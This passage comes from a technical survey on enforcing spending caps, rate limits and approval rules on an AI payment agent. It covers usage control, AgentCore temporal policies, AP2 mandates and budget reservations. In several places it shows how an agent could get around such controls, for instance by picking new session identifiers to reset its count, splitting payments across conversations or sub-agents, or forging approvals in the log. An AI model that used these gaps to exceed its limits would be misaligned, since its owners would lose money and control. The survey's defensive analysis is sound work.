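One line of implementations extends XACML, a standard language for access policies, into U-XACML, which adds attribute updates and rules that must keep holding during use. *Usage Control on Cloud systems* (Carniani, D'Arenzo and colleagues, 2016), from the group behind U-XACML, applies usage control to rented virtual machines. In its example, a researcher starts a machine for a three-year project, and the project team then connects to it directly, so the cloud provider gets no further request that it could refuse. If the provider requires an excellent reputation but checks only at the start, the machine keeps running even if the researcher's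 reputation later drops. With usage control, the system suspends the machine when that happens.

Denis, Laurent and Chabridon (2023), in *Integrating Usage Control into Distributed Ledger Technology for Internet of Things Privacy*, describe the messages in such a system:

1. The enforcement point reports that somebody is trying to start a use.
2. The system fetches the policy and the current attributes, and the policy engine evaluates them.
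3. If the answer is "permit", the system gives the use a number and adds it to a list of uses in progress.
4. The enforcement point reports that the use has started.
5. The system keeps evaluating the policy. If it finds a violation, it tells the enforcement point to end the use.
6. When the use ends, the system removes it from the list and cancels its subscriptions to the attributes.

Denis and colleagues call each use on the list a session, which is much narrower than the session that R1 needs.

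UCON+, a later and more flexible model, monitors attributes and evaluates the authorization again when one changes (van Binsbergen, Steketee and colleagues, 2025, *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control*). Its designers can also replace UCON's fixed sequence of before, during and after with their own phases (Hariri, 2024, *Extensible Model and Policy Engine for Usage Control and Policy-Based Governance*). One of Hariri's applications follows personal data from collection to destruction. A payment run could likewise have a phase in which it waits for a person, so that the policy covers R4's handover. Casbin's *Usage Control (UCON)* describes a simpler option for developers, an add-on that gives the Casbin authorization library conditions, obligations and continuous monitoring.

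However, an engine that waits for attributes to change would miss R4's silence, because the time of the approval service's last reply stays the same while the service is silent. Only the clock changes, so the engine needs a timer that goes off two minutes after each reply, or it has to check at regular intervals. Park and Sandhu do not specify the interval. If the engine checked at the start of every minute, it would detect the silence at 10:09:00, 30 seconds late, and the agent could start more payments in the meantime.

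### Two payments at once, and values that arrive late

Suppose "spent" is $2,000 and the agent requests two more payments of $2,000 at the same moment, which the system handles in parallel. Both checks read $2,000 and compute a new total of $4,000, and both updates write $4,000. The agent has now paid $6,000, but the attribute is $2,000 too low. A later request for $1,000 would also pass and bring the real total to $7,000.

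If updates added to the total instead of overwriting it, the attribute would correctly show $6,000, but both payments would already have passed the check. The system has to check and update the attribute in one step that no other payment can interrupt, for instance by locking the attribute. Park and Sandhu mention locks but leave them to implementers.

The formal version does not resolve concurrency either. Zhang and colleagues assume that every update happens instantly. They show that two kinds of decision rule and six kinds of update rule can express any UCON policy, and that every such set of rules has a sequence of states that satisfies it. But they construct that sequence for a single use, and they name concurrency as a subject for further research. Eighteen years later, in *Specifying a Usage Control System*, Schöpp, Xu and colleagues (2023) still listed concurrency among the difficulties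 in specifying exactly how a UCON+ system should behave.

Old values are a problem even if there is only one payment at a time. If the policy engine reads "spent" from a copy that is ten seconds behind, the total omits a payment made five seconds ago, and the engine may allow too much. If the approval service's replies are delayed, the service appears to have been unresponsive for longer than it has, and the system may stop a run that should have continued. The owners can probably tolerate an unnecessary stop, so keeping the spending total current is more important than avoiding delays in the replies.

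Some attributes also change for reasons outside the policy. Carniani and colleagues give the example of an electronic wallet, whose balance falls when the policy charges for a new machine and rises when the user deposits money. Similarly, the agent's budget might have to cover payments that staff make by hand. The system then depends on the bank or the accounting software to report those payments. Hariri criticizes UCON for having no way to govern values that come from outside parties, and UCON+ adds policies that prepare such values and check whether they are trustworthy.

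### What the agent is using

Continuous control makes sense for a virtual machine that runs for three years, but a payment call may finish in 200 milliseconds, before any attribute has had time to change. For calls this short, only UCON's decision before use and its attribute updates are useful.

The ongoing rules can only apply to a longer use. This could be a conversation with the agent, a job such as the payment run, or a delegation, in which one agent lets another act for it until a task is done. The choice determines what a revocation stops. If each conversation counts as a separate use, an agent that loses its permission in one conversation could carry on in another.

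*Towards Activity-Centric Access Control for Smart Collaborative Ecosystems* (Gupta and Sandhu, 2021) proposes a preliminary framework in which the basic unit of control is a lasting activity. Its examples involve connected devices on a farm, where a sprinkler must not start while a drone is spraying weeds. Whether an activity may start can depend on which others are running or have finished, and on how often it has already taken place. Gupta and Sandhu argue that UCON does not cover such relations because its obligations fall on users and its conditions concern the environment. UCON could still store "spraying in progress" as an attribute, so the difference is mostly convenience.

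Revocation also works only while the system can still stop the action. A cloud provider can suspend a machine, and a gateway can refuse the next payment in a run, but neither can recall money that has left the bank.

### Approvals that go out of date in a queue

A call that takes milliseconds may still wait a long time between approval and execution. If an agent queues payments for another program to send later, the facts behind an approval may have changed by the time the payment is sent. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a way to catch these outdated approvals.

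The proposal ties an agent's permissions to current evidence that it can act safely. The evidence must be valid and apply to the present situation. It supports claims about the agent, which a policy translates into permissions, up to a ceiling set by the person or organization the agent acts for. For example, suppose tests have shown that a trading agent works well in calm markets. If the market is then severely disrupted, the tests remain valid but no longer apply. The system might lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval for its orders or restrict it to recommendations, although neither the agent nor the policy has changed.

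Each version of the agent's permissions has a number, the authority epoch, which goes up by one whenever the permissions change, even when they become wider. In Shajari's example, the system approves an order under epoch 41 and the order goes into a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, and epoch 42 begins. The enforcement point rejects the order when it arrives because its approval still carries the number 41. The order can go ahead only after a complete new authorization under epoch 42.

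The method is simple because the enforcement point only has to compare two numbers, but it also rejects orders that the new limits would allow. If the accounts-payable agent's limit fell from $2,500 to $1,000 per payment, even a queued payment of $400 would need a new approval.

Epochs alone do not prevent two simultaneous payments from breaking R1. If both have approval under epoch 41 and that epoch is still current, both pass. Shajari adds a second, optional version number for the facts behind an approval, which could include the running total. The first payment would then change the total and make the second approval out of date. This works only if the enforcement point compares the version numbers and makes the payment in one uninterrupted step, so Shajari makes the strength of the guarantee depend on how the system commits an action.

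Shajari tested an implementation with prepared trading scenarios. These included cases where the agent's permissions shrank and recovered with the evidence, changes that should have had no effect, and orders with outdated approvals. A local gateway rejected the orders with outdated approvals before they reached a simulated broker. The tests show that the mechanism can work as designed in one setting, but because no real broker took part, they do not show what happens if permissions change after an order has passed the gateway. The tests covered only trading, and Shajari does not claim that the method prevents harmful behavior in general.

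### Deciding in advance what to remember

UCON policies read attributes, not the trace, so someone has to decide in advance which parts of the history to store as attributes. This is easy for a total but harder for rules about order.

In UCON, each invoice could have a list of the unused approvals that R3 requires. When a member of staff approves invoice 1041 at 09:30, an update adds that time to the list. When the agent requests payment at 09:45, the list contains an approval that is 15 minutes old, so an update removes it and the system then allows the payment. At 10:00 the list is empty, so the system denies a second payment. This enforces R3 but splits it between the approval policy and the payment policy, so a reader needs both to understand the rule.

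Zhang and colleagues include operators for the past, such as "once" and "since", in their logic, but they assume that "once" goes back no further than the request that started the current use. The approval was a separate use, so the payment policy can refer to it only through an attribute. They also use attributes for other rules about history. To keep the same person from both preparing and issuing a check, the system stores the preparer's name on the check. For the Chinese Wall policy, it stores what each user has already opened.

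A forgotten update can disable such a rule without any error message. For example, the ban on outside email after the agent has opened the payroll file works only if every tool that can open the file sets the attribute "payroll opened". If a developer adds a file viewer that doesn't set it, the agent can read the file with that viewer and then send the email. With R3, a forgotten update in a new approval tool would be safer, because the system would block payments that had a valid approval.

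What the system has stored also limits new rules. Suppose the owners discover a fraud and want to stop payments to any supplier whose bank details the agent changed in the past week. If no attribute recorded those changes, the policy cannot identify the affected suppliers, and the rule will not cover a full week until a week after someone adds the attribute. With a complete trace, the policy engine could look up the changes and apply the rule at once.

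## Choosing where the history is kept and whose actions it covers

Some program has to keep the record, whether a policy reads a stored total or a complete trace. The owners of the accounts-payable agent have to decide where to keep it and which payments to count together. A poor choice on either can make R1 fail, even if the policy compares the numbers correctly.

### Four places for the record

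| Place | Who updates it | Are check and update one step? | After a restart | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute store that supplies totals to a stateless engine | The application | Only if the application locks the total until it has added the payment | The total survives if the application saved it | Payments that no program reports |
| Event log inside the policy engine | The engine, at each call | Only if the rule counts requests instead of finished payments | The history survives if the log is durable | Calls that bypass the gateway |
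| Ledger at the service that makes the payment | The service, as it pays | They can be, in one database transaction | The ledger survives with the service's other accounts | Approvals, and payments through other services |
| Signed token that the agent carries | Nobody | No | The token is unchanged | Every earlier use of the token |

An attribute store is the easiest to add to an existing system, and its advocates can fairly object that R1 then needs no new language. With the running total in the context, one line of Cedar is enough:

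```
when { context.spentLast24h + context.input.amount <= 5000 }
```

The policy correctly compares whatever total it receives, but it cannot check that the total is accurate. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* notes that Cedar policies have no access to files or the network, so they cannot look up the payments. Suppose the agent has paid $4,000 by 11:30, and the program that keeps the total in memory restarts at noon. The program then supplies a total of $0, and the policy allows the 15:00 payment of $2,000. Cedar's automated analysis would not find this fault, because the solver considers every possible total and has no access to the true one.

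Every stateful design, including Dogwood, depends on some component to count correctly. But a Dogwood policy specifies which events to add up and over what period, whereas applications that use an attribute store may each define the total differently.

A variant of the attribute store keeps the definition in the policy. Zaharia, Nasi and colleagues, in *Contextual Policies in Omnigent*, describe open-source software from Databricks that wraps existing agents such as Claude Code. Each policy is a function that takes the stored state and a new event and returns a decision and changes to the state. An auditor can therefore read the comparison and the update in one place. The Omnigent server stores the state between calls, and it still has to do so reliably and receive every event.

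AgentCore keeps the history inside the policy engine, which records each call and its outcome for temporal policies. AWS notes that a rule about an action also counts the request that the engine is deciding on. If the rule adds up requests, an agent's third request for a $2,000 payment brings the total to $6,000, and the engine denies it. A rule that adds up responses would let three simultaneous $2,000 payments through, because the engine records a response only after the call has finished, as InfoQ reports from AWS's own example.

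The drawback of counting requests is that they include calls that failed or that the engine denied, as AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains. After the denied payment at 15:00, the sum stays at $6,000 although the company has paid only $4,000. The engine would then deny a $900 payment at 15:10, even though R1 allows it. An agent that keeps retrying could lock itself out of its budget for a day.

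AWS also limits each temporal condition to a window of 24 hours. R1 just fits, but a monthly budget does not.

A ledger at the payment service includes every payment from the company's account, even those that staff make by hand. This makes it the best place for R1 if the service offers such a limit. If it doesn't, the company can keep the ledger in its own payment tool and make sure no other program has the bank password.

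The ledger suits the other rules less well. A bank does not know whether the agent has opened the payroll file, and it learns about approvals only if the payment tool passes them on. It may not even know which agent is paying. According to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a retailer may recognize the company that provides an agent but not the particular agent, and the payment service may label the same customer differently. R3 therefore belongs in the event log, where the engine can match an approval with a payment.

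### Why a signed spending cap cannot count

A signed token appears to avoid the need for a record, because it carries the agent's limits. Macaroons, for example, are tokens whose holder can add restrictions, called caveats, but cannot remove them. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that uses macaroons for delegation, where an agent can pass on a narrower version of its permissions but never a wider one.

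Suppose the owners sign a token that permits payments of up to $5,000 in total, and two payment services accept it. The agent uses it for two payments of $2,000 through service A and then two more through service B. Each service verifies the signature and sees only its own $4,000 in payments, which is below the cap, but the agent has paid $8,000 in total. A's payments don't change the token, so B cannot learn from it what A has paid.

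Service A could return a new token with a caveat that limits further spending to $1,000, but the agent can still present its old copy to B. To reject the old copy, B would have to know that A had replaced it, which again requires a shared record. If only one service accepts the token, that service can read the limit from the token and track the spending itself. The owners could also divide the budget in advance, with a separate token for each service.

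The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open protocol that Google announced in 2025, uses signed credentials called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how they work when the user is absent. The user first approves an open mandate, which lists constraints such as permitted merchants or a maximum price. The agent later signs a closed mandate for one purchase and presents both. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, must check the purchase against the constraints on payment, and so must the payment network if it takes part.

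A verifier can check some constraints, such as a maximum for each payment, from the two mandates alone. Version 0.2 also has a budget constraint for repeated purchases, which AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines as follows:

requested amount + amounts from earlier closed mandates ≤ maximum

An AP2 mandate contains the limits but not how much of them has been used, so the verifier must add the amount of each approved purchase to a running total. A related constraint limits how often the agent may reuse the mandate, for example monthly and at most 12 times, and it also requires a record of earlier uses.

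The budget's definition does not specify which verifier keeps the total or how several verifiers would share it. An open mandate can allow more than one means of payment. AP2's example lists a card and an account with UPI, India's instant-payment system. If different credential providers supplied the two and each counted only its own approvals, the agent could spend a $1,000 budget twice.

AP2 makes the agent mainly responsible for preventing such double spending. According to AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, the part of the shopping agent that runs on a language model must not sign overlapping closed mandates until it has receipts that reject the earlier ones. AP2 allows but does not require credential providers, networks and payment processors to reject overlapping mandates. Relying mainly on the agent is odd, since AP2 also treats every language model as a potential attacker.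 AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests a safer design, in which ordinary code checks each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's key. If that code also recorded the amounts, it would serve as a ledger on the agent's side.

The rules for repeated purchases do not fit together well either. The specification forbids a shopping agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one. A successful purchase produces no rejection, so taken literally, the rule forbids a second purchase under a monthly budget. AP2 also does not yet support a total for the goods bought across purchases, because each checkout must match the full list of items in the mandate. According to the documentation, any extension would have to prevent duplicate orders.

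AP2 also cannot express R1 exactly, because its budget covers the whole life of a mandate rather than a moving 24-hour window. The owners could issue a new $5,000 mandate every midnight, but the agent could then spend $5,000 shortly before midnight and another $5,000 shortly after.

### Which payments count together

In AgentCore, a temporal policy adds up events within a session. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* explains that the calling application creates a session identifier and sends it with each request. The gateway groups events by this identifier and the caller's authenticated identity. An identifier the gateway has not seen before starts a new session with an empty history, so the count toward any limit restarts from zero. AWS recommends using a new identifier for each conversation.

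Suppose the agent makes the payments at 09:00 and 11:30 in one conversation and the 15:00 payment in another. In the second conversation the sum is only $2,000, so the engine allows the payment even though it breaks R1. Across ten conversations, the agent could pay $50,000 without exceeding $5,000 in any of them.

Delegation can split the total in the same way. Suppose the agent, in a single conversation, divides the invoices between two sub-agents, X and Y. X pays at 09:00 and 11:30, and Y pays at 15:00. If each calls the gateway under its own identity, the gateway keeps two histories, even if both send the same session identifier, so Y's payment also passes.

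Which payments the engine adds up depends on the key, the value that an event must share with others to count with them. The following table shows the total that the engine finds before the 15:00 payment under four possible keys, if each conversation is a separate task:

| Payments that count together | Two conversations | Two sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Same session and same immediate caller | $0: allow | $0: allow |
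| Same immediate caller, in any session | $4,000: deny | $0: allow |
| Same task, including its sub-agents | $0: allow | $4,000: deny |
| Same top-level agent, including all its sessions and sub-agents | $4,000: deny | $4,000: deny |

Only the last key, the identity of the agent the owners gave the budget to, restores R1 in both cases. This identity must stay the same across conversations, and every sub-agent's call must include it.

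AgentCore can approximate this key if the application sends the same session identifier for all of the agent's conversations. AWS suggests a fixed identifier per user for daily limits, although its policy authoring guide lists a daily limit across a customer's concurrent sessions among the rules that AgentCore cannot enforce. The two statements are compatible because a policy cannot include events from another session, but an application can put several conversations into the same session.

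AgentCore passes sub-agents a signed token containing the session identifier and the original caller's identity. Sub-agents X and Y cannot change this token, so the gateway adds their payments to the same history. The token avoids the weakness of a signed spending cap because it only identifies the session, and the gateway does the counting. It works only within a single AWS account and Region. If a call passes through other software, such as another company's gateway, that software must forward the token.

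The gateway also keeps a separate history for each caller, which can split a total that should stay whole. If three clerks use the accounts-payable agent and each signs in with a separate account, the gateway keeps three histories, even under one session identifier, and the agent could pay $15,000 a day. Separate histories help services that give each customer a budget, as AWS points out, but R1 limits the agent as a whole, so all its payments need to reach the gateway under one identity. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that AWS has previewed separate identities for agents. The preview also includes dollar limits, but these apply to spending on AI models and would not stop payments to suppliers.

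A broad session has a drawback, since each request belongs to only one session and all temporal policies use that session's history. If every conversation shares a session, opening the payroll file in one also blocks outside email in the others, which may be too strict for unrelated tasks. Separate sessions can be too lax, because the agent could save the payroll data to a shared file in one conversation and email it in the next. They also make R3 too strict, because an approval from one conversation does not count in another, so the engine refuses a payment that should pass.

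Some systems avoid this compromise by giving each rule its own key. Zaharia and colleagues describe how a company using Omnigent can add a daily spending limit for each user as well as one for each session. AgentCore has separate rate limits that group calls by caller, target or tool instead of by session. They measure traffic, not payments, so they cannot enforce R1. They might help with R2, but AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* warns against relying on them alone for security. If the rate-limit service is unavailable, or the gateway cannot determine the caller, the request goes ahead.

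### Who can reset the count

An agent can get around a per-session limit if it can start new sessions itself. AWS gives the example of a payment assistant limited to three transfers per session, in case an attacker takes it over or it gets stuck in a loop. If the assistant can choose its own session identifier, it can make three transfers, pick a new identifier and make three more. The identifier should therefore come from a program that the model cannot influence.

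The same applies to the identity in the key. AgentCore can identify a user by a plain header, and AWS notes that AgentCore does not check the header's value against an authenticated user. If the owners built the key from that header, a program that sent the wrong value could charge a payment to somebody else's budget.

The owners can also reset the count by accident, because adding or updating any temporal policy ends the engine's open sessions. AWS does this because the recorded history may not match the new rules. Suppose the agent has paid $4,000 by 11:30, and at noon the owners lower R1's limit from $5,000 to $4,500. The next request in the old session fails with an error. The application then starts a new session with an empty history, and the agent can pay another $4,500 that day, for a total of $8,500, even though the owners meant to tighten the limit. Editing an unrelated ordering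 rule would also have reset the total.

The owners could suspend payments for 24 hours after each change, or keep R1 in a ledger that the change does not affect. An application with a fixed session identifier also needs a way to replace it, since the old one no longer works. Session expiry is less of a concern because AgentCore ends a session after 24 hours without activity, by which time every payment has dropped out of R1's window.

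### What the log must guarantee

Even with the right key, a rule about history can only be as reliable as the events in the log. InfoQ lists the conditions AWS sets for anyone who runs Dogwood on their own log, and each affects the accounts-payable agent.

The log must authenticate events so that only the enforcement point or the tools themselves can add them. If the agent could write to the log, it could record an approval for invoice 1041 that nobody gave, and R3 would allow the payment. An outsider who could add fake payments could use up the agent's budget and stop it from paying anyone.

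Timestamps must come from a clock that the agent cannot set. If the payment at 09:00 arrived with yesterday's date, it would fall outside R1's window, and the engine would allow $2,000 too much. For R2, even a few seconds' difference between two servers' clocks can change whether a fourth payment falls within the five minutes.

Names must stay the same as well. If a developer renames the tool "pay_invoice" to "pay_bill" and updates the policy to match, the new rule doesn't count payments logged under the old name, so the total drops to zero even though no event is missing from the log.

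A platform that serves several companies must keep their histories separate. Otherwise one company's payments could count against another's limit, or its approval could release another's payment. AgentCore separates callers by identity, but only if the gateway authenticates them. On a gateway without authentication, all callers who send the same session identifier share one history, and AWS describes temporal policies there as advisory.

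The log also needs durable storage and a retention period. The engine must keep events for at least as long as the longest window in any rule. R1 requires 24 hours, and the rule against paying suppliers whose bank details the agent changed in the past week would require seven days. Events should not stay in the log indefinitely, because tool calls contain sensitive data such as account numbers, and a longer log can slow each decision. The owners could delete events from the engine's log once no rule needs them and keep a separate archive for auditors, with its own access rules and deletion date.

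## Enforcing budgets and rate limits

Even with a complete and trustworthy log, the engine still needs a correct way to count. R2 allows at most three payments in any five minutes, but two common kinds of rate limiter can let six through when set to three payments per five minutes. R1 can fail when several payments run in parallel, because the total may not yet include money on its way to the bank.

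### Three ways to count calls

A fixed-window limiter divides the clock into blocks of length W and counts the calls in the current block. It allows a call if the count is below the limit N, and resets the count to zero when the next block begins. An interval of length t can touch up to ⌈t/W⌉ + 1 blocks, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, so the limiter can admit up to N(⌈t/W⌉ + 1) calls in that interval.

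For R2, N is 3 and W is five minutes. The agent could pay at 10:04:57, 10:04:58 and 10:04:59, and again at 10:05:00, 10:05:01 and 10:05:02. That is six payments in five seconds, although neither block contains more than three. PromptGate's *Rate Limits*, the documentation of a small gateway project, acknowledges the same weakness in its limiter. With a limit of one call per minute, calls at 13:59:55 and 14:00:05 both succeed.

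A sliding log enforces R2 exactly as written. It stores the time of each accepted call. When a new request arrives, the limiter deletes the times that are more than W old and allows the request if fewer than N remain. After the three payments just before 10:05, the log would still hold three times at 10:05:00, so the limiter would refuse the request made then. The next payment could go ahead just after 10:09:57.

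One of the examples in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* is nearly identical to R2. The policy counts the transfer requests made in the last five minutes and forbids a transfer if the count exceeds three. Because the count includes the request being decided, the condition has to be "more than three". With "three or more", the engine would refuse the third transfer.

The third method is the token bucket, which agentguard's *Rate Limiting*, the documentation of a library that limits agents' tool calls, describes. The bucket starts full, with b tokens, and refills continuously at a rate r until it is full again. Each call takes one token, and an empty bucket blocks the call. (These tokens are permits and have nothing to do with the tokens of text that model providers charge for.) The limiter only needs to store the level and the time of the last update:

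level(now) = min(b, level(last) + r × (now − last))

At the start of any interval of length t, the bucket holds at most b tokens, and it gains at most rt during the interval. Since each call uses one token, the bucket admits at most b + rt calls.

The obvious setting for R2, a bucket that holds three tokens and refills at three per five minutes (one every 100 seconds), allows up to 3 + 3 = 6 payments in five minutes. If the bucket is full at 10:00:00, the agent can make three payments at once and one more as each new token arrives, at 10:01:40, 10:03:20 and 10:05:00. The sixth payment comes at the very end of the five minutes, but the fourth, at 10:01:40, already breaks R2.

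| Method | Allows a call if | Stores | Most calls in time t | Most payments in five minutes with R2's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | The current block has fewer than N calls | A counter and the start of the block | N × (⌈t/W⌉ + 1) | 6 |
| Sliding log | The last W contains fewer than N calls | The times of the last N calls | N × ⌈t/W⌉ | 3 |
| Token bucket | The bucket holds at least one token | The level and the time of the last update | b + rt | 6 |

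Smaller settings can make a bucket obey R2, but they make it stricter than R2. Calls come in whole numbers, so the bucket obeys R2 if b + rt is below 4 when t is five minutes. A bucket of three must then refill more slowly than one token per five minutes, which holds the agent to less than a third of the long-run rate that R2 permits. A bucket of one can refill at two tokens per five minutes, but it refuses the second of two simultaneous payments.

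PromptGate uses fixed windows because sliding windows need more computing resources. The difference matters to a service that tracks thousands of callers with limits of thousands of calls each, and such a service can usually absorb a short burst. R2 requires only three stored times, so the owners have little reason to accept an approximation. They could not set one up with AgentCore's separate rate limits anyway, because AWS's *Rate limit metrics* lists only seconds and minutes as periods for counting requests.

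### Requests, responses and three payments at once

A version of R1 that adds up responses lets three simultaneous payments of $2,000 through, whereas one that adds up requests stops the third. The table shows the totals behind these decisions if the agent has paid nothing else in the last 24 hours:

| Payment | Finished payments so far | Decision if R1 adds up responses | Requests so far, including this one | Decision if R1 adds up requests |
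|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second | $0 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| Third | $0 | Allow | $6,000 | Deny |

In Dogwood the two versions differ by a single word, as InfoQ points out. In simplified notation, the correct one is:

```
forbid pay_invoice when
    sum of amount over pay_invoice::request
    in the last 24 hours > 5000
```

The version with "response" passes any test that makes one payment at a time, so a developer may not notice the mistake until the agent starts making payments in parallel. The choice of comparison sign also matters. AWS's example of a budget forbids a transfer once the sum reaches the threshold, so the agent can never spend the full budget. R1 allows "at most $5,000", so it should forbid a payment only when the sum is "greater than" $5,000.

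A running total works only if the engine records each request before deciding the next. According to AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a session can have only one authorization request in progress at a time, so two payments cannot both be checked against the old total. AWS recommends narrow sessions because of this limit. R1 requires a session wide enough to hold all of the agent's payments, so the owners would have to accept that payments wait while earlier ones are decided.

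Some rules need to check the log for responses rather than requests. In AWS's example of a cool-down, the agent may not repeat a transfer within a minute of the last one. If the policy checked for requests, each transfer's own request would already be in the log and count as a recent transfer, so the engine would deny every transfer.

AWS's example of a single-use approval also checks for responses, permitting a transfer if none has finished since the latest approval. AWS calls this essential, again because a request would otherwise block itself, but it can let concurrent requests through. If the agent sends two transfers right after one approval, neither has finished when the engine checks the second, so both pass. The same problem would break R3. A safer version would count the transfer requests since the approval, including the current one, and permit at most one.

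AWS's guide to writing policies from natural language counts denied requests too, but *Authoring temporal policies* describes a request event as the record of an authorized request, and a denied request as producing an error event. The difference affects how R2 treats an agent that pays at 10:00, 10:01 and 10:02 and then retries a fourth payment every minute. If denied requests don't count, the fourth payment goes through just after 10:05. If they do, the last five minutes always contain more than three requests, and the agent stays blocked for as long as it keeps retrying. The owners can find out whether denied requests count by sending a few requests that R2 should deny and checking when the next one passes.

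### Reserving money before spending it

Adding up requests keeps the agent within R1, but it also charges the budget for payments that never happened. A reservation avoids this. The ledger keeps two totals, one for settled payments and one for reserved amounts, and each payment goes through four steps:

1. Estimate the most that the call can cost.
2. In one indivisible step, check that settled + reserved + requested is at most the cap and, if so, add the requested amount to the reserved total. Otherwise, refuse the call.
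3. Execute the call.
4. If the call succeeded, remove the reservation and add the actual cost to the settled total. If it certainly had no effect, just release the reservation.

Here are the same three payments, this time with a bank that rejects the second:

| Event | Settled | Reserved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First payment requested | $0 | $2,000 | Goes to the bank |
| Second payment requested | $0 | $4,000 | Goes to the bank |
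| Third payment requested | $0 | $4,000 | Refused, as the sum would be $6,000 |
| Bank makes the first payment | $2,000 | $2,000 | Settled |
| Bank rejects the second payment | $2,000 | $0 | Released |
| Third payment requested again | $2,000 | $2,000 | Goes to the bank |

A policy that added up requests would have refused the third payment until the next day.

For a budget that never resets, one database statement can carry out the second step:

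```
UPDATE budget
SET reserved = reserved + 2000
WHERE settled + reserved + 2000 <= 5000
```

If the database changes no row, the payment does not start. R1 takes more work because its 24-hour window moves. The program has to lock the list of payments, add up those in the window, and add the new reservation before releasing the lock. A reservation has to stay in the total however old it is, because the bank can still send a payment it has held for 25 hours.

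*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proves that this order of steps keeps spending within the budget. For each instruction j to a paid service, let r_j be the amount reserved, u_j the limit written into the instruction, and a_j the amount charged so far. If the system reserves before it issues the instruction, u_j never exceeds r_j, and if the service respects the limit, a_j never exceeds u_j. Adding up all instructions gives

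Σ a_j ≤ Σ u_j ≤ Σ r_j ≤ B,

where B is the budget. A system that records spending only when a receipt arrives has a period in which an instruction is out but nothing in the ledger covers it, which is the mistake of adding up responses. The guarantee also rests on two facts that no arithmetic can supply. The service must not charge more than the instruction allows, and no other program may use the credentials for the service.

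The proof assumes that a reservation never shrinks. A system that releases reservations, as in the fourth step, must first confirm that the instruction can no longer take effect.

### When nobody knows whether a payment went through

After a crash or a timeout, it is hard to be certain whether an action took effect. For example, the connection might drop after the agent's software sends the payment request for invoice 1041 but before the bank replies. The bank may have paid the supplier, or it may never have received the request.

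Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a runtime that sits between agents and the resources they use, and that treats this uncertainty as a separate outcome. Before it contacts an outside service, the runtime saves a record of what it is about to do, together with a reservation for the maximum usage. It then checks the permissions once more, sends the call and classifies the result. If the runtime restarts in the middle, it works from the saved record. Applied to the $2,000 payment, its rules come out like this:

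| State of the saved record | The $2,000 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared, and the call certainly never left | Release it | The agent may try again |
| Sent, and the bank confirmed the payment | Settle it | None |
| Sent, and no clear answer came back | Charge the full amount | Look for a receipt, and do not resend automatically |

Zhang insists that a missing reply, a timeout or a dead process is never evidence that nothing happened. If the software released the $2,000 it had reserved after a timeout and paid again, the supplier might receive $4,000 while the ledger showed $2,000. Keeping the money reserved avoids this, but two timeouts can then tie up $4,000 of the agent's budget even if no money has left the account. Somebody then has to check with the bank, unless the bank lets the software look up a payment's status.

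The accounting can also fail after the payment has succeeded. Agent libOS then keeps the unresolved reservation for its recovery process. It cannot treat the payment and the ledger entry as a single transaction, because the bank is outside its database.

An idempotency key is a unique label that the caller attaches to a payment to make retries safer. If a service that supports these keys receives the same label again, it returns the first result instead of paying twice. Zhang notes that these keys and stable receipts help establish what happened, but they do not change the rule for missing evidence. A retry with the same key can keep its original reservation, because the two attempts can result in only one payment, but an attempt with a new key needs a new reservation.

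Ordinary code should generate the key, because a model might invent a new one for each attempt, and the service would then not recognize a retry. If the code used only the invoice number as the key, the bank would treat the second installment of invoice 1041 as a repeat of the first and never pay it. Combining the invoice number with the approval number would distinguish the installments. The service also has to store the key for as long as anyone might retry.

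Retries expose another difference between R1 and R2 at a gateway that counts requests. Two attempts with the same key can cause at most one payment, but the gateway records two requests and counts the amount twice. To avoid this, the policy would have to count distinct keys, or the owners could enforce both rules in the payment tool, where the code can identify attempts at the same payment.

### Reported overruns and a test of locking

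The best evidence of budgets failing concerns the cost of running agents. Providers charge for the tokens, or pieces of text, that a model reads and writes, so an agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogs 63 such overruns. One user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending, and another spent $235 in four days on a loop in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

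Khan selected 21 agent projects on GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars and either a budget setting or an issue about runaway costs, then searched their issues for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". Of 167 candidates, 110 reported a loss, explained a mechanism or included a maintainer's acknowledgment. Khan classifies 63 of these as confirmed incidents. The rest are gaps that maintainers acknowledged (28), requests for budget features (14) and borderline cases (5).

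A second person, without seeing Khan's labels, sorted the entries into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, statements by maintainers and feature requests. The two agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This does not directly support the count of 63, which Khan describes as part of a separate editorial grouping. They agreed only moderately on the causes of the overruns, with a kappa of 0.44. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries, and 11 entries involved work handed to several sub-agents.

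The catalog cannot show what share of agents overspend, because Khan looked for projects and issues that mentioned cost problems. Khan claims only that the problem recurs across independent projects. A second search, of 20 popular projects chosen without cost keywords, found candidate cases in 12. One person coded these cases, often from a title and a first comment, and the number of projects with a complaint is not a failure rate. Khan also found no case in which software prevented an overrun before a user paid, but people rarely open an issue when an overrun is prevented.

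For the cases with several sub-agents, Khan built a small reproduction. Three sub-agents share a budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent, and each makes one call to Claude Haiku 4.5. A call costs 23 units, so all three cost 69. In the faulty version, each sub-agent checks the budget, waits for the model's reply and only then records the cost. All three therefore check an untouched budget. Khan compared this version with four others, with 30 trials each:

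| Version | Budget | Trials over budget | Calls allowed per trial | Spent per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared budget without a lock | 60 | 30 of 30 | 3 | 69 |
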